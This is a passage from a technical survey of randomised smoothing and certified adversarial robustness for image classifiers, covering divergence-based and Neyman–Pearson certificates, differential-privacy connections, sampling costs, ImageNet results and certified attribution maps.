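where τ is the largest divergence an attack can cause. If the minimum is above zero, the top label stays ahead. The problem is convex, so the computer can find its true minimum, and one can impose limits on several divergences at once. Another version of the method uses the full distribution of the base model's graded scores instead of the votes. Because the method requires only a bound on the divergence, it works for many kinds of noise besides Gaussian, and Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to audio as well as images.

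Most divergences give loose certificates, but hockey-stick divergences can give tight ones. The hockey-stick divergence of P from Q at level β is the largest value of P(S) − β · Q(S) over all events S. Its name comes from the shape of its function f, which is flat and then rises in a straight line. If β = e^ε, the divergence is the smallest δ for which P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ for every event S, so it is the δ of differential privacy. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that two hockey-stick divergences, at levels chosen to suit the votes, give the best certificate that the votes allow.

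Rose and Oprea (2026) restate this result in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* and note that it connects DP, convex optimisation and hypothesis testing. They advise using hockey-stick divergences when one can compute them, and Rényi divergences of all orders otherwise. Rényi divergences are often easier to compute for complicated noise because they add up over independent sources.

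### The largest radius the votes can support

Cohen and colleagues instead asked how badly any base model could behave, given its votes. Suppose an attack shifts the image by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. The base model picks the top label on some set of noisy images, and this set has probability p under the original noise. The worst case is the set that has the lowest probability under the shifted noise, among all sets with probability p under the original noise.

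The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) identifies the worst set. Each possible noisy image has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability density under the shifted noise divided by its density under the original noise. The worst set contains the images with the lowest ratios, added in increasing order until the set's probability under the original noise reaches p. Any other set with the same original probability replaces some of these images with ones that have higher ratios. This exchange cannot lower the set's probability under the shifted noise, so no other set is worse.

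For two Gaussians of equal width, the logarithm of this ratio rises in a straight line along the direction of the shift and does not change in any other direction. The worst set is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the worst base model is a linear classifier. Measured from the original image in standard deviations of the noise, the boundary lies at a distance of Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The attack moves the centre of the noise r standard deviations towards the boundary, so the top label keeps a probability of at least

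Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r).

Filling a set from the highest ratio downwards gives the corresponding limit for the runner-up, whose probability on the attacked image is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r). Since Φ is an increasing function, the top label is sure to stay ahead if Φ⁻¹(p) − r is greater than Φ⁻¹(q) + r. Solving for r and multiplying by σ gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

For votes of 0.99 and 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 2.33σ. With noise of σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58, compared with 0.48 from the Rényi bound and 0.14 from PixelDP.

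The table compares the three radii, in units of σ, when the runner-up has all the votes that the top label lacks.

| Top label's share of votes | PixelDP | Rényi bound | Neyman–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.059 | 0.202 | 0.253 |
| 0.9 | 0.390 | 1.032 | 1.282 |
| 0.99 | 0.555 | 1.908 | 2.326 |
| 0.999 | 0.569 | 2.576 | 3.090 |

The Rényi bound gives 80% to 83% of the best radius in every row, while PixelDP gives 18% to 30%. PixelDP barely improves once the vote is above 0.99, because its noise formula requires ε to be at most 1.

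Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a radius larger than R for Gaussian noise from p and q alone. For any attack larger than R, there is a base model with exactly the votes p and q whose smoothed prediction the attack changes. When there are two labels, the linear classifier from the derivation is such a model. For a given amount of noise and a given pair of votes, the attacks that one can rule out therefore form exactly a ball of radius R in the ℓ2 norm.

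If the base model is a linear classifier with two labels, smoothing changes none of its answers and the certificate gives the exact distance to its decision boundary. Neural networks are not linear, and their predictions can be safe well beyond the certified radius R. When Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier at one and a half times that radius, they succeeded on only some of the images.

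Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the base model than its votes under one noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the Neyman–Pearson certificate as the tightest available from the prediction probability alone, and also uses votes under a second noise distribution. An estimate of how steeply the top label's probability changes around the image can also enlarge the radius. Both methods require extra sampling.

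### Smoothing as a statistical test

DP also limits how well anyone can tell two distributions apart, so we can state it in the same terms as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A test for telling them apart looks at one output of a mechanism and raises an alarm if the input seems to have been x′ instead of x. Its false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the input was x, and its miss rate is the probability of no alarm when the input was x′.

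In 2019 Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su used the trade-off function, the lowest possible miss rate at each false alarm rate, to define a version of DP called f-DP. (This f is a trade-off function and has nothing to do with the f in f-divergence.) A mechanism is f-DP if, for all neighbouring inputs, every test with false alarm rate a has a miss rate of at least f(a). If f(a) = 1 − a, no test does better than random guessing. For Gaussian noise and an attack of r standard deviations, the function is

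G_r(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r).

With r = 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, for example, even the best test misses 74% of the time.

An (ε,δ) pair describes a much cruder trade-off function, made of straight lines:

f(a) = max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε · a, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − a)).

For Gaussian noise the true function is a smooth curve, and each sloping line touches it at a single point, so a certificate based on one pair is exact for some votes and loose for others. With an attack of 2.33σ, the steeper line for ε = 2.71 touches the curve at a false alarm rate of 0.01. This is the runner-up's vote in the example, which is why that ε did best in the first table.

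Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, rewrote randomised smoothing in these terms by treating the base model as a test. Count every vote for a label other than the top one as an alarm. The false alarm rate on the original image is then 1 − p. On the attacked image, a miss is a vote for the top label, so the top label keeps a probability of at least f(1 − p). Now count only votes for the runner-up as alarms. The false alarm rate is q, and the runner-up's probability on the attacked image is at most 1 − f(q). The label is safe if

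f(1 − p) > 1 − f(q).

Substituting G_r for f turns the left side into Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r) and the right side into Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r). These are the limits that Cohen and colleagues derived, so the radius is the same. Lyu and colleagues, who include Mathias Lecuyer of the PixelDP team, present this as PixelDP with a better version of DP. The condition holds for any mechanism with a known trade-off function.

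### Recovering the radius from the privacy profile

The privacy profile, which is the curve δ(ε), contains the same information as the trade-off function in a form that is often easier to compute. It extends to negative values of ε, for which the multiplier e^ε is below 1. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, prove that one can convert either into the other without loss. The best trade-off function for a mechanism is

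f(a) = max over all ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − δ(ε) − a).

Half of this follows from the definition of DP. If the top label has probability p on the original image and p′ on the attacked one, then p ≤ e^ε · p′ + δ(ε), so p′ is at least e^(−ε) · (p − δ(ε)). This holds for every ε, so we can choose the ε that gives the highest lower bound. The other half of the proof shows that this bound is the true minimum of p′, because a trade-off function is convex, and a convex curve is the upper edge of the straight lines that touch it from below.

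Earlier work had established the conversion when the neighbouring relation is symmetric, meaning that x′ is a neighbour of x whenever x is a neighbour of x′. Saxena and colleagues extend it to one-way relations, such as "x′ is x with some records removed". Their certificate requires that

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − q − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is PixelDP's lower limit on the top label's probability, except that ε can now be set to the best value for the given votes. The second term is the same lower limit on the probability that the base model picks any label other than the runner-up. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the top label's lowest possible probability exceeds the runner-up's highest.

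For Gaussian noise a short calculation recovers the Cohen radius. With the profile given at the start of the section, the first term is the maximum of

e^(−ε) · (p − Φ(r/2 − ε/r)) + Φ(−r/2 − ε/r).

When we differentiate with respect to ε, the two terms that contain the normal density cancel, which leaves −e^(−ε) · (p − Φ(r/2 − ε/r)). This is zero when Φ(r/2 − ε/r) = p, so the best ε is

ε = r · (r/2 − Φ⁻¹(p)).

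At this value the first bracket is zero and the second part becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r), as in the Neyman–Pearson argument. Replacing p with 1 − q gives 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r) for the other term. The sum is above 1 exactly when r < (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2.

For p = 0.99 and r = 2.33, the best ε for the top label is −2.71. It is negative because the tightest limit on a label with nearly all the votes comes from limiting how much the remaining 1% can grow. PixelDP's rule divided the top label's score by e^ε for a positive ε, which greatly exaggerated its possible fall. (Anyone who takes a formula for negative ε from Rose and Oprea should note that they subtract 1 − e^ε from the hockey-stick divergence there, so that it is zero for identical distributions. The profile used here does not subtract it.)

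The match with Neyman–Pearson is exact if a single pair of inputs is the worst case at every ε, as it is with Gaussian noise. For some mechanisms, one kind of tampering is worst at small ε and another at large ε. A single profile that covers both then describes an attacker stronger than any real one. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by giving each kind of tampering its own profile and checking the certificate against each.

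### Whether certificates still need differential privacy

Lyu and colleagues describe their work as reconnecting smoothing with DP after researchers had abandoned DP for hypothesis testing. That switch was reasonable for a single layer of Gaussian noise, because the Neyman–Pearson formula takes one line, while f-DP and privacy profiles take more work to give the same radius. But the later results show that DP gives the best possible radius once PixelDP's noise formula and decision rule are both corrected, so the definition of DP was not what made the early certificates weak.

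The argument for returning to DP applies to systems with more than one random step. Suppose a classifier takes a noisy look at an image, uses it to decide which regions matter, and then takes a second noisy look at those regions only. The second step depends on the random result of the first. Applying the Neyman–Pearson lemma directly would require working out the likelihood ratio for both steps together under the worst attack. Rose and Oprea explain that this is feasible only for simple kinds of noise, and that any change to the noise or the attacker's powers requires a laborious new derivation.

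Composition allows one to analyse each step separately, whatever the earlier steps produced. For Gaussian noise with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_k, Lyu and colleagues prove that the whole sequence has the same certified radius as a single step whose noise σ satisfies

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k².

Two looks with noise of √2 · σ each therefore count as one look with noise of σ. Averaging two independent copies of the image, each with noise of √2 · σ, would also give noise of σ, so letting the second look depend on the first does not reduce the certified radius.

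Composition is harder for other kinds of noise. The rule for combining trade-off functions is exact in theory, but Saxena and colleagues point out that there is no practical way to compute the result in general. Privacy profiles, however, can be combined numerically. The privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, adds up over independent steps, so software can compute the distribution of the total and read the profile from it. Saxena and colleagues used Google's DP library this way to combine noise during training with noise on the test image. The Rényi divergences used by Li and colleagues are even simpler to add up but give smaller radii.

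Experiments by Lyu and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether multi-step systems are worth building. They built a two-step classifier to resist attacks measured in the infinity norm, where PixelDP is weak. In the first step, a small network takes a noisy copy of the image and produces a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise. An attacker can change a masked image less, so the second step needs less noise for the same guarantee. The classifier then works on a weighted average of the two noisy copies. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and removes the rest, the noise on the remaining pixels is about 0.63 times what ordinary smoothing would use.

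The gains were large on tasks with much irrelevant detail. In one test, Lyu and colleagues pasted small CIFAR-10 photographs onto backgrounds of 96 by 96 pixels. Under heavy noise, the two-step classifier's accuracy on unattacked images was 56.3%, compared with 33.8% for ordinary smoothing and 41.3% for the best rival method. When the task was to tell whether the mouth in a photograph of a face was slightly open, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. That radius is about one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, so these certificates cover only tiny changes.

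Lyu and colleagues designed both tasks to reward a classifier that can ignore most of the image, and they certified only 200 images in the CIFAR-10 test. Without the added backgrounds, a mask that is the same for every image did slightly better than the adaptive one at low and medium noise. On unmodified ImageNet photographs the improvement was at most 1.6 percentage points of certified accuracy. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12. The masks give no advantage against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker can put the entire change into pixels that the mask keeps.

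These results are good evidence that composition can give valid certificates for adaptive classifiers, but they only weakly suggest that ordinary image classification needs them. A stronger argument for composition is that earlier researchers made mistakes without it. Lyu and colleagues report that the main adaptive versions of two previous methods, which fitted the noise to each test image, had no valid certificate. The proofs did not cover the step that chose the noise, which an attacker can influence by altering the image. One earlier adaptive method had a sound proof, but it could adjust only the overall noise level. Its accuracy with 96-pixel backgrounds and heavy noise was 10.4%, about the same as guessing.

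## What certificates cost as inputs and models grow

The formula for the certified radius contains the noise level and the votes, but not the number of pixels or the size of the network. However, if an attacker may change every pixel slightly, the certificate becomes much weaker as the number of pixels grows. With a larger network, each of the thousands of runs needed for a certificate takes more computation. The noise also reduces accuracy, and the proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform.

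### Small changes to every pixel

A standard test of robustness lets an attacker change every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, which is a limit on the infinity norm of the change. A change of up to t in each of an image's d colour values has an ℓ2 norm of at most t√d, so dividing the ℓ2 radius from Gaussian smoothing by √d gives a valid infinity-norm radius. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. With σ = 0.5 and votes of 0.99 and 0.01, the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 becomes an infinity-norm radius of 0.003, about three quarters of one brightness step.

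In 2020 three groups studied whether some other kind of noise could avoid this loss, and all of them obtained largely negative results. The shortest proof is by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. Suppose the noise on each colour value is independent and comes from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Measure attacks in the ℓs norm, which is the s-th root of the sum of the s-th powers of the changes. If p is at least one half, the largest radius R that the votes p and q can support satisfies

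R ≤ σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/s)) · (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√q).

At s = 2, the limit does not depend on the number of values, d. As s grows, the ℓs norm approaches the infinity norm and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

To prove this, Kumar and colleagues consider a base model that adds up all the values in the noisy image. An attack that adds t to every value raises the total by dt. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel, so the attack grows faster than the noise as d increases. The model returns the top label when the total, minus its value on the original image, is below a threshold a, and the runner-up when it is above a threshold b. The thresholds are set to produce the votes p and q. By symmetry, the smoothed label changes once dt passes the midpoint (a + b)/2. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands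 far from its mean, gives a ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p)) and b ≤ σ√d/√(2q). Dividing the midpoint by d gives the theorem for the infinity norm.

For the 224-by-224 image and votes of 0.99 and 0.01, the bracket equals 20 and the limit is 0.018σ. Covering an 8-step attack (0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) therefore requires a σ of at least 1.7 for noise of any shape. With Gaussian noise, the certified radius is only 0.006σ, so σ would have to be 5.2. Pixel values on this scale cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so even a σ of 1.7 makes the noise more than three times as strong as the image. Uniform noise works well against ℓ1 attacks but is far worse here. Kumar and colleagues prove that its infinity-norm radius is below 2√3 · σ/d, or about 0.00002σ for this image, even if every vote goes to the same label.

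In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption that the noise is independent across values. They consider any noise that, for every possible base model, keeps the label stable whenever the top label leads by more than some gap. They show that an allowed attack can then change the probability of any event by at most that gap, which amounts to (0,δ)-DP with δ equal to the gap. They also find at least d/2 mutually perpendicular attacks that have a small infinity norm but a large ℓ2 norm. The noise has to hide all of these shifts, so it must be large overall. For the infinity norm, the variance of the noise on at least 99% of the values has to grow in proportion to d.

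The constant in this bound is small because Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise it. For an 8-step attack on the same image and a gap of 0.5, the bound requires typical noise of about 0.6 per value, whereas Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 18. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the required noise grows than for estimating how much noise an image of this size needs.

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove the most general result, which holds even when the noise distribution varies from image to image. They show that for any useful scheme that relies only on label probabilities, the infinity-norm radius it can certify must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so other noise can improve on it only by a constant factor.

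Much depends on what counts as useful. Yang and colleagues require that, for any two images at distance 1 or more, some base model can tell the noisy versions apart. This is quite demanding in the infinity norm, although they call it a very mild assumption. Two images that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at distance 1, but a classifier can recognise dogs without detecting that difference.

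Higher resolution also makes stronger noise tolerable. If an image has twice the resolution in each dimension, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double without hiding more of the picture. The infinity-norm radius then stays the same, because σ and √d have both doubled. The theorems therefore rule out strong certificates with moderate noise, but not classifiers that tolerate more noise as images grow. Current classifiers cannot yet handle σ = 5 on ImageNet, since one of the stronger systems described below falls to 56% accuracy at σ = 1.

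*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the certified ℓ2 radius also shrinks as the input dimension d grows. It quotes a theorem by Yihan Wu and colleagues that limits this radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a certain share of the noise. The conclusion holds only if the total amount of noise stays fixed while the number of pixels rises. With Gaussian noise of fixed σ, the ball's radius is close to σ√d, so √d cancels and the limit is about 5σ at any dimension.

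### Using more than the votes

All these limits apply to certificates that use only label probabilities, usually under a single noise distribution. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the weakness comes from this way of certifying, not from smoothing itself, because the certificate must hold for even the worst base model with those probabilities.

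Ettedgui and colleagues illustrate the point with a cone-shaped region of wrong answers whose tip touches the image. When the cone is very narrow, almost every noisy copy gets the right label, and an attack hardly changes that. But the certificate does not take the region's shape into account, and in high dimensions the probability it guarantees for the right label can fall almost to zero. To see whether such cases occur in practice, they ran CIFAR-10 classifiers with two widths of uniform noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the right label became more likely under the wider noise. They prove that such an increase cannot occur at a point where the single-noise certificate is the best possible.

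They propose probing the base model with several noise distributions when computing the certificate, while still using only one to make predictions. The extra probes don't reduce accuracy, and a generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma turns the results into a bound that is never worse than the usual one. With enough distributions, the bound comes as close as desired to the true worst case, but the general proof requires a number of distributions that grows exponentially with d. Two are enough if the boundary is known to be a cone around a known point, but this isn't known for neural networks. Ettedgui and colleagues left working certificates to future research because fitting the worst-case region remains a hard optimisation problem.

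*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* is more practical because it uses only one extra distribution and gives a working algorithm for it. Under assumptions about the base model, the paper proves that the ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which would keep the infinity-norm radius constant as images get larger. Another option is the version of the f-divergence method that uses the full distribution of the model's scores, though Yang and colleagues describe it as 100 times slower than methods that use only votes.

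### How many runs a certificate needs

Because the certifier estimates the votes from repeated runs, the number of runs limits the radius. Let γ be the highest acceptable chance of a false certificate, and suppose that all n runs return the same label. If the label's true probability is p, a unanimous result has probability pⁿ. A true probability below γ^(1/n) would make a unanimous result less likely than γ, so the certifier can claim that p is at least γ^(1/n). The other labels then share at most 1 − p, and the certified radius is

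R = σ · Φ⁻¹(γ^(1/n)).

No other result from n runs gives a larger radius, so this is a cap on what the method can certify, even for a perfect base model. With γ = 0.001, the caps are:

| Runs per image | Lower limit on the top label's probability | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
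| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

The last tenfold increase in the number of runs adds only about half a σ to the certified radius. When votes are less decisive, the radius stops growing sooner. If 99 of 100 runs agree, the certified radius is about 1.35σ. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, it is 2.29σ, already close to the 2.33σ that exact vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01 would give.

The usual practice is 100,000 runs per image at a failure rate of γ = 0.001, according to Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method that certifies without sampling, argues that this rate is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it would take far more runs. The concern about the rate is reasonable, since an operator who certifies a million inputs could issue a thousand false certificates.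 But lowering it takes fewer extra runs than *LipNeXt* suggests. The cap on the certified radius depends on γ^(1/n), where n is the number of runs, so going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of runs needed for the same radius.

The number of runs is a bigger problem, because each run is a full pass through the network. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, measured the time to certify one ImageNet image on a single A800, a data-centre graphics processor. An ordinary classifier took 1 minute 20 seconds for 100,000 runs. With a diffusion model added to remove the noise first, just 10,000 runs took 3 minutes 52 seconds, and a version with several denoising steps and five votes per noisy copy took 52 minutes. Lei and colleagues trained one network to recognise noisy images directly, which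 cut the time for 10,000 runs to 6 seconds. Their largest model took 1 minute 41 seconds for 100,000 runs. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take one processor 58 days, so researchers usually certify a few hundred.

The runs are independent. In *Position*, a critique of certified defences, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note that many processors can share them. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

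A fixed number of runs is also wasteful when the operator only needs to know whether an image is safe at one chosen radius. If the votes are split after ten runs, another 99,990 will rarely help. But checking an ordinary confidence interval after every run, and stopping when it looks favourable, gives many chances to be wrong. Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously at all stopping times with probability at least 1 − γ.

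One of his constructions recalculates the interval only when the number of runs reaches a power of two, and gives the k-th check a failure allowance of γ/(k(k+1)). These allowances never add up to more than γ, however long the test continues. The other construction treats the runs as a betting game in which, for each possible value of p, an imaginary gambler bets on the next vote at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1/γ is at most γ, so the test can reject a value if its gambler wins that much.

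The following figures are the average number of runs that the betting test and an earlier adaptive method needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was safe at a given radius. The earlier method tries a few preset sample sizes in turn.

| ℓ2 radius | Earlier adaptive method | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

These are large reductions from 100,000 runs, but they apply to a yes-or-no decision at a radius fixed in advance. An operator who wants the largest possible radius for each image still needs many runs, because the caps in the earlier table still apply. Voráček also improves the standard confidence interval by adding an extra random draw, which makes its failure rate exactly γ. For a unanimous vote over 100,000 runs, this typically raises the cap only from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ, and the reported radius then depends partly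 on a random draw unrelated to the image.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also tightens the intervals by dividing the labels into groups before estimating their probabilities. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that certification is nearly ten times faster when a formula replaces most of the sampling, though the formula relies on the linear approximation described earlier.

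### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and what it costs

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, for the strongest recent smoothing systems. Accuracy at radius 0 is the share of images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly without declining to answer.

| System | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (100 images) | several | 79 | 74 | 64 | – | – |
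| Lei and colleagues, largest model (500 images) | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser and large classifier | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser and large classifier | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

The last two rows are a baseline from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). The value at radius 2.0 is zero because the sampling used 10,000 runs, which cap the radius at 3.20σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

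The same cap shows that the figures from Lei and colleagues do not all come from one classifier. They trained a separate version for each noise level, and only the version for σ = 1.0 can certify anything at radius 2.0. The 77.4% at radius 0 almost certainly comes from a version with less noise. Someone who must choose one classifier before deployment will therefore do worse at some radii than the row suggests.

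Lei and colleagues report gains of up to 11.6 percentage points over diffusion denoising, but they paired the denoiser with a classifier the same size as one of their smaller models. With the larger classifier that Sun and colleagues used, denoising matches Lei and colleagues' best model at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, but trails it by 3 points at radius 0 and by 5 to 9 points at 1.5 and 2.0. Lei and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage in speed. They also found that certified accuracy rose with model size and training batch size, with no sign yet of levelling off.

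Smoothing strong enough to give these certificates considerably lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The large classifier in the baseline is a BEiT model, and Shpilevskiy and colleagues report that this type of model classifies 88.6% of unaltered images correctly without smoothing. Smoothing reduces this to 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1.0. Better denoisers and training have reduced the loss, but some of it may be unavoidable. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) proves that a classifier can learn some tasks without error before smoothing but not after it, because noise can blur together inputs from different classes.

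Sun and colleagues tried to raise certified accuracy by choosing the noise level σ separately for each image. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level, and a second labels the image at that level. They prove that the result holds within the smaller of the two certified radii, because no attack of that size can change either the noise level or the label. Their abstract reports relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over another method that adapts the noise, on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their system certifies 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% of images at these radii, which is less than the plain classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies at all three. On CIFAR-10 the plain classifier also does better at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. The adaptive system does better at larger radii, where the plain one can certify nothing, but it takes 60% longer to run.

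Even the best of these results cover only small changes as measured by the infinity norm. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by one brightness step gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, and changing every value by eight steps gives 12.2. The best figure in the table at radius 1.5 is 40%.

### When computers round the noise

The proofs treat pixel values and noise as real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round every sum. As a result, some noisy values can arise from one image but not from a slightly different one. In principle, a base model could use the last digits of its input to distinguish the two images, however strong the noise. The certificate would then be false, because its proof assumes that the noise hides the difference.

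Privacy researchers met this problem first. In 2012 Mironov showed that the textbook method of generating Laplace noise on a computer leaves gaps in the set of possible outputs, and that the gaps depend on the secret answer. An attacker could break the DP guarantee with a few queries, and all four general-purpose DP systems then publicly available were vulnerable. His fix limits the range of the noisy answer and rounds it to a coarser grid, which removes the revealing digits.

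Ten years later, Voráček and Matthias Hein showed that randomised smoothing has the same flaw. In an example built to exploit rounding, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although a change of size 0.8 altered the label. They extended the construction to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10 images. A normally trained network is unlikely to rely on the last digits of its input, but the certificate is supposed to hold for every base model, including one an attacker has tampered with.

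They also proposed a repair for images with a fixed set of brightness levels, which covers ordinary image files. If the noise takes values only on a fine grid that includes those levels, the computer can add it to the image without any rounding error. The result has the same distribution as the ideal noisy image after rounding to the grid, and rounding is post-processing, so the original proof applies. The method runs at nearly the same speed as ordinary smoothing and gave very similar certificates for the classifiers they tested. However, developers have to know about the flaw to fix it. Even computer-checked proofs, such as those Sun and colleagues verified in the proof assistant Lean, do not rule it out, because theorems about ideal noise do not cover the program that generates the noise.

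That program also has to draw its noise from the right distribution. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), an attacker who controls the random number generator replaces the Gaussian noise with its absolute value. The reported radius is then more than 1.5 times the correct one for 28% of images.

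## Certifying explanations of a prediction

Many image classifiers come with an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the label. The simplest kind, a gradient map, shows how sensitive the predicted label's score is to a small change in each pixel's value. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) mention medical research that uses such maps to find signs of disease in photographs of the retina.

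A certificate for the label does not guarantee that the map is robust. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that an imperceptible change to an image can move most of the highlighted pixels while the label stays the same. The label depends only on which score is highest, whereas a gradient map depends on the slope of that score, which can change sharply even where the score hardly changes. Levine and colleagues found that training a network on attacked images, which makes its labels harder to change, did not make its maps robust. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a skin photograph altered so that the diagnosis stays right but the map highlights the wrong patch of skin for the doctor.

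### Certifying the top k pixels

Nobody knows the correct map for a given image, so researchers certify how much the map can change. They usually compare only the highest-scoring pixels, because software rescales a map before displaying it and the absolute scores mean little. The top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pixels on the original image that are also among the k highest on the altered one. If k is 2,500 and the two sets share 1,640 pixels, the overlap is 0.656. A certificate gives a lower limit β on this overlap for every change to the image up to a given size.

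Levine and colleagues produced the first such certificates from randomised smoothing. They started from SmoothGrad, a popular method that averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Plain averaging gave guarantees too weak to use. Their version, Sparsified SmoothGrad, sets a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's average is then the probability that it ranks in that top share under noise. Clipping only the top 1% of scores to the same value worked almost as well, which suggests that a few extreme scores were the main reason the original guarantees were weak.

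These averages behave like the vote shares of labels, so the bounds that Cohen and colleagues proved for classifiers also apply to them. If an attack changes the input by r standard deviations of the noise, a pixel with average a still ranks above one with average b when Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b) ≥ 2r.

Comparing the averages of two pixels is enough to certify the overlap. Suppose k is 1,000 and at least 800 of the top pixels must stay in the top group. To prevent this, an attack must replace at least 201 of them. Ranks 801 to 1,000 contain only 200 pixels, as do ranks 1,001 to 1,200, so at least one pixel that drops out must have ranked 800 or better, and at least one that replaces them must have ranked 1,201 or worse. The attack must therefore move the second pixel ahead of the first. If the 800th pixel has an average of 0.9 and the 1,200th has 0.5, no attack smaller than 0.64σ can reduce the overlap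 below 800.

The certifier has to estimate all 150,528 averages of a standard ImageNet image at once. With the 50 noisy copies that SmoothGrad's developers recommended, each estimate could be off by up to 0.395 at 95% confidence, so the two pixels would need averages at least 0.79 apart. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the error to 0.031. Even so, the main guarantees they plot are for an ℓ2 attack of size 0.03, about enough to change one colour value by eight brightness steps.

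### Rényi-Robust-Smooth

Liu and colleagues wanted certificates for other norms, especially the infinity norm, and maps that needed fewer noisy copies. Their method, Rényi-Robust-Smooth, adds noise from a generalised normal distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−(|x|/s)^b), where s sets the width and b sets the shape. The noise is Laplace for b = 1 and Gaussian for b = 2, and it approaches uniform noise as b grows.

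For each noisy copy, the method computes a gradient map and ranks the pixels. It then replaces each pixel's original score with a fixed score v_j, where j is the pixel's rank. These fixed scores fall as the rank gets worse and add up to 1. The final map m averages these scores over all the copies.

Sparsified SmoothGrad in effect gives equal scores to all pixels down to a cut-off and zero to those below it. Liu and colleagues instead let the scores fall gradually around the cut-off, which helps when there are few copies. With five copies and a sharp cut-off, a pixel's average can take only six values, so many pixels tie.

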